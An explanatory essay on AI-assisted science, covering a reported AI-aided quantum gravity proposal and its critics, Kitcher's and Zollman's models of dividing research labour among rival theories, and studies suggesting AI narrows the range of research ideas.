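On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, on which he had worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the 83-page paper covers space without matter. The theory recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, with a correction to that formula. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had provided the computing power, praised the work. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt".

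A judge can check the derivations now, and might give the theory some credit if Chandrasekaran didn't use the entropy formula to build it. But this result doesn't favour his theory over its main rivals, because string theory gives the same basic formula for certain black holes, and loop quantum gravity gives it once physicists set an adjustable number. He would need to derive something measurable that the rivals don't predict, and current experiments can hardly reach the conditions where the theories are likely to differ.

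### Keeping rival theories alive

When nobody can tell which theory is right, a community can support several. Patel thinks that a society of AI scientists will need members with idiosyncratic biases who pursue their own ideas for decades. Nielsen agrees that keeping rival research programmes alive is very important, because astronomers who proposed an unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in an orbit were right about Neptune but wrong about Vulcan.

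The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed the problem in 1990 as one of dividing labour. Suppose that theory A has a 70% chance of being right and theory B 30%. If a theory is right, each scientist working on it has an independent 40% chance of finding the evidence that proves it. With *a* scientists on A and *b* on B, the chance that the community succeeds is

$$0.7\,(1 - 0.6^a) + 0.3\,(1 - 0.6^b)$$

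| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 6 | 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 5 | 92% |

If all ten scientists work on theory A, which is more likely to be right, they do worse than if four of them work on theory B. Kitcher noticed that ambition can help. Suppose the successful group shares one unit of credit equally. Each of ten scientists on A can expect about 0.07 units, but one who works alone on B can expect 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. In this example, scientists keep moving to B until eight are on A and two are on B, which is much better than having all ten on A, though not the best split.

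Copies of one AI model don't naturally spread out like this, because they tend to judge the same evidence the same way. But a developer can assign four of the ten copies to theory B. Patel's idiosyncratic biases may therefore be less necessary for AI than for people, as long as someone has already thought of B.

Kevin Zollman's computer simulations (2007 and 2010) suggest that scientists can communicate too much. In his model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows that. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 55%. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment has a 26% chance of curing four or fewer. If everyone sees such results immediately, a few unlucky trials may lead the whole community to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that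 would correct the mistake. When the scientists saw only a few colleagues' results, they reached the right answer more often but took longer.

Later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that this benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the treatments are very similar and the samples are small. Zollman also found that stubbornness can replace limited communication, but that combining the two is harmful because the community then takes far too long to agree. So Patel's "super unreasonable and obstinate" scientists should at least read each other's results.

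### Whether AI narrows the range of ideas

Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) compared research with and without AI tools in 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used the tools published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. These are correlations, and the tools included older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. Scientists may have used AI mostly in fields with plenty of data, which would concentrate research there even if the tools produced varied ideas.

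More direct evidence comes from asking models for ideas. When Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Using models from different companies may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

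Better instructions can make an AI system's ideas more varied. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch found in 2024 that GPT-4's ideas for new products were normally more alike than those of groups of students. When they told it to work in steps and make its ideas different from one another, its ideas became nearly as varied as the students'. But different product ideas are much easier to produce than different theories of gravity.

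AI may also widen research by working on more problems. Tao says AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth, and he would like models to try every standard technique on many neglected problems. Scientists could then make progress on more questions while trying a narrower range of approaches to each.

Developers can also keep groups of candidates separate within a system. FunSearch divided its programs into groups called islands, which improved without exchanging programs. From time to time it emptied the weaker half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from one of the others. This gave different approaches time to develop, which Zollman's results support, but it relied on a scorer to decide which islands were weaker. With rival theories, someone would have to decide how long to support one that is behind, and Prout's hypothesis would have been behind for most of a century.
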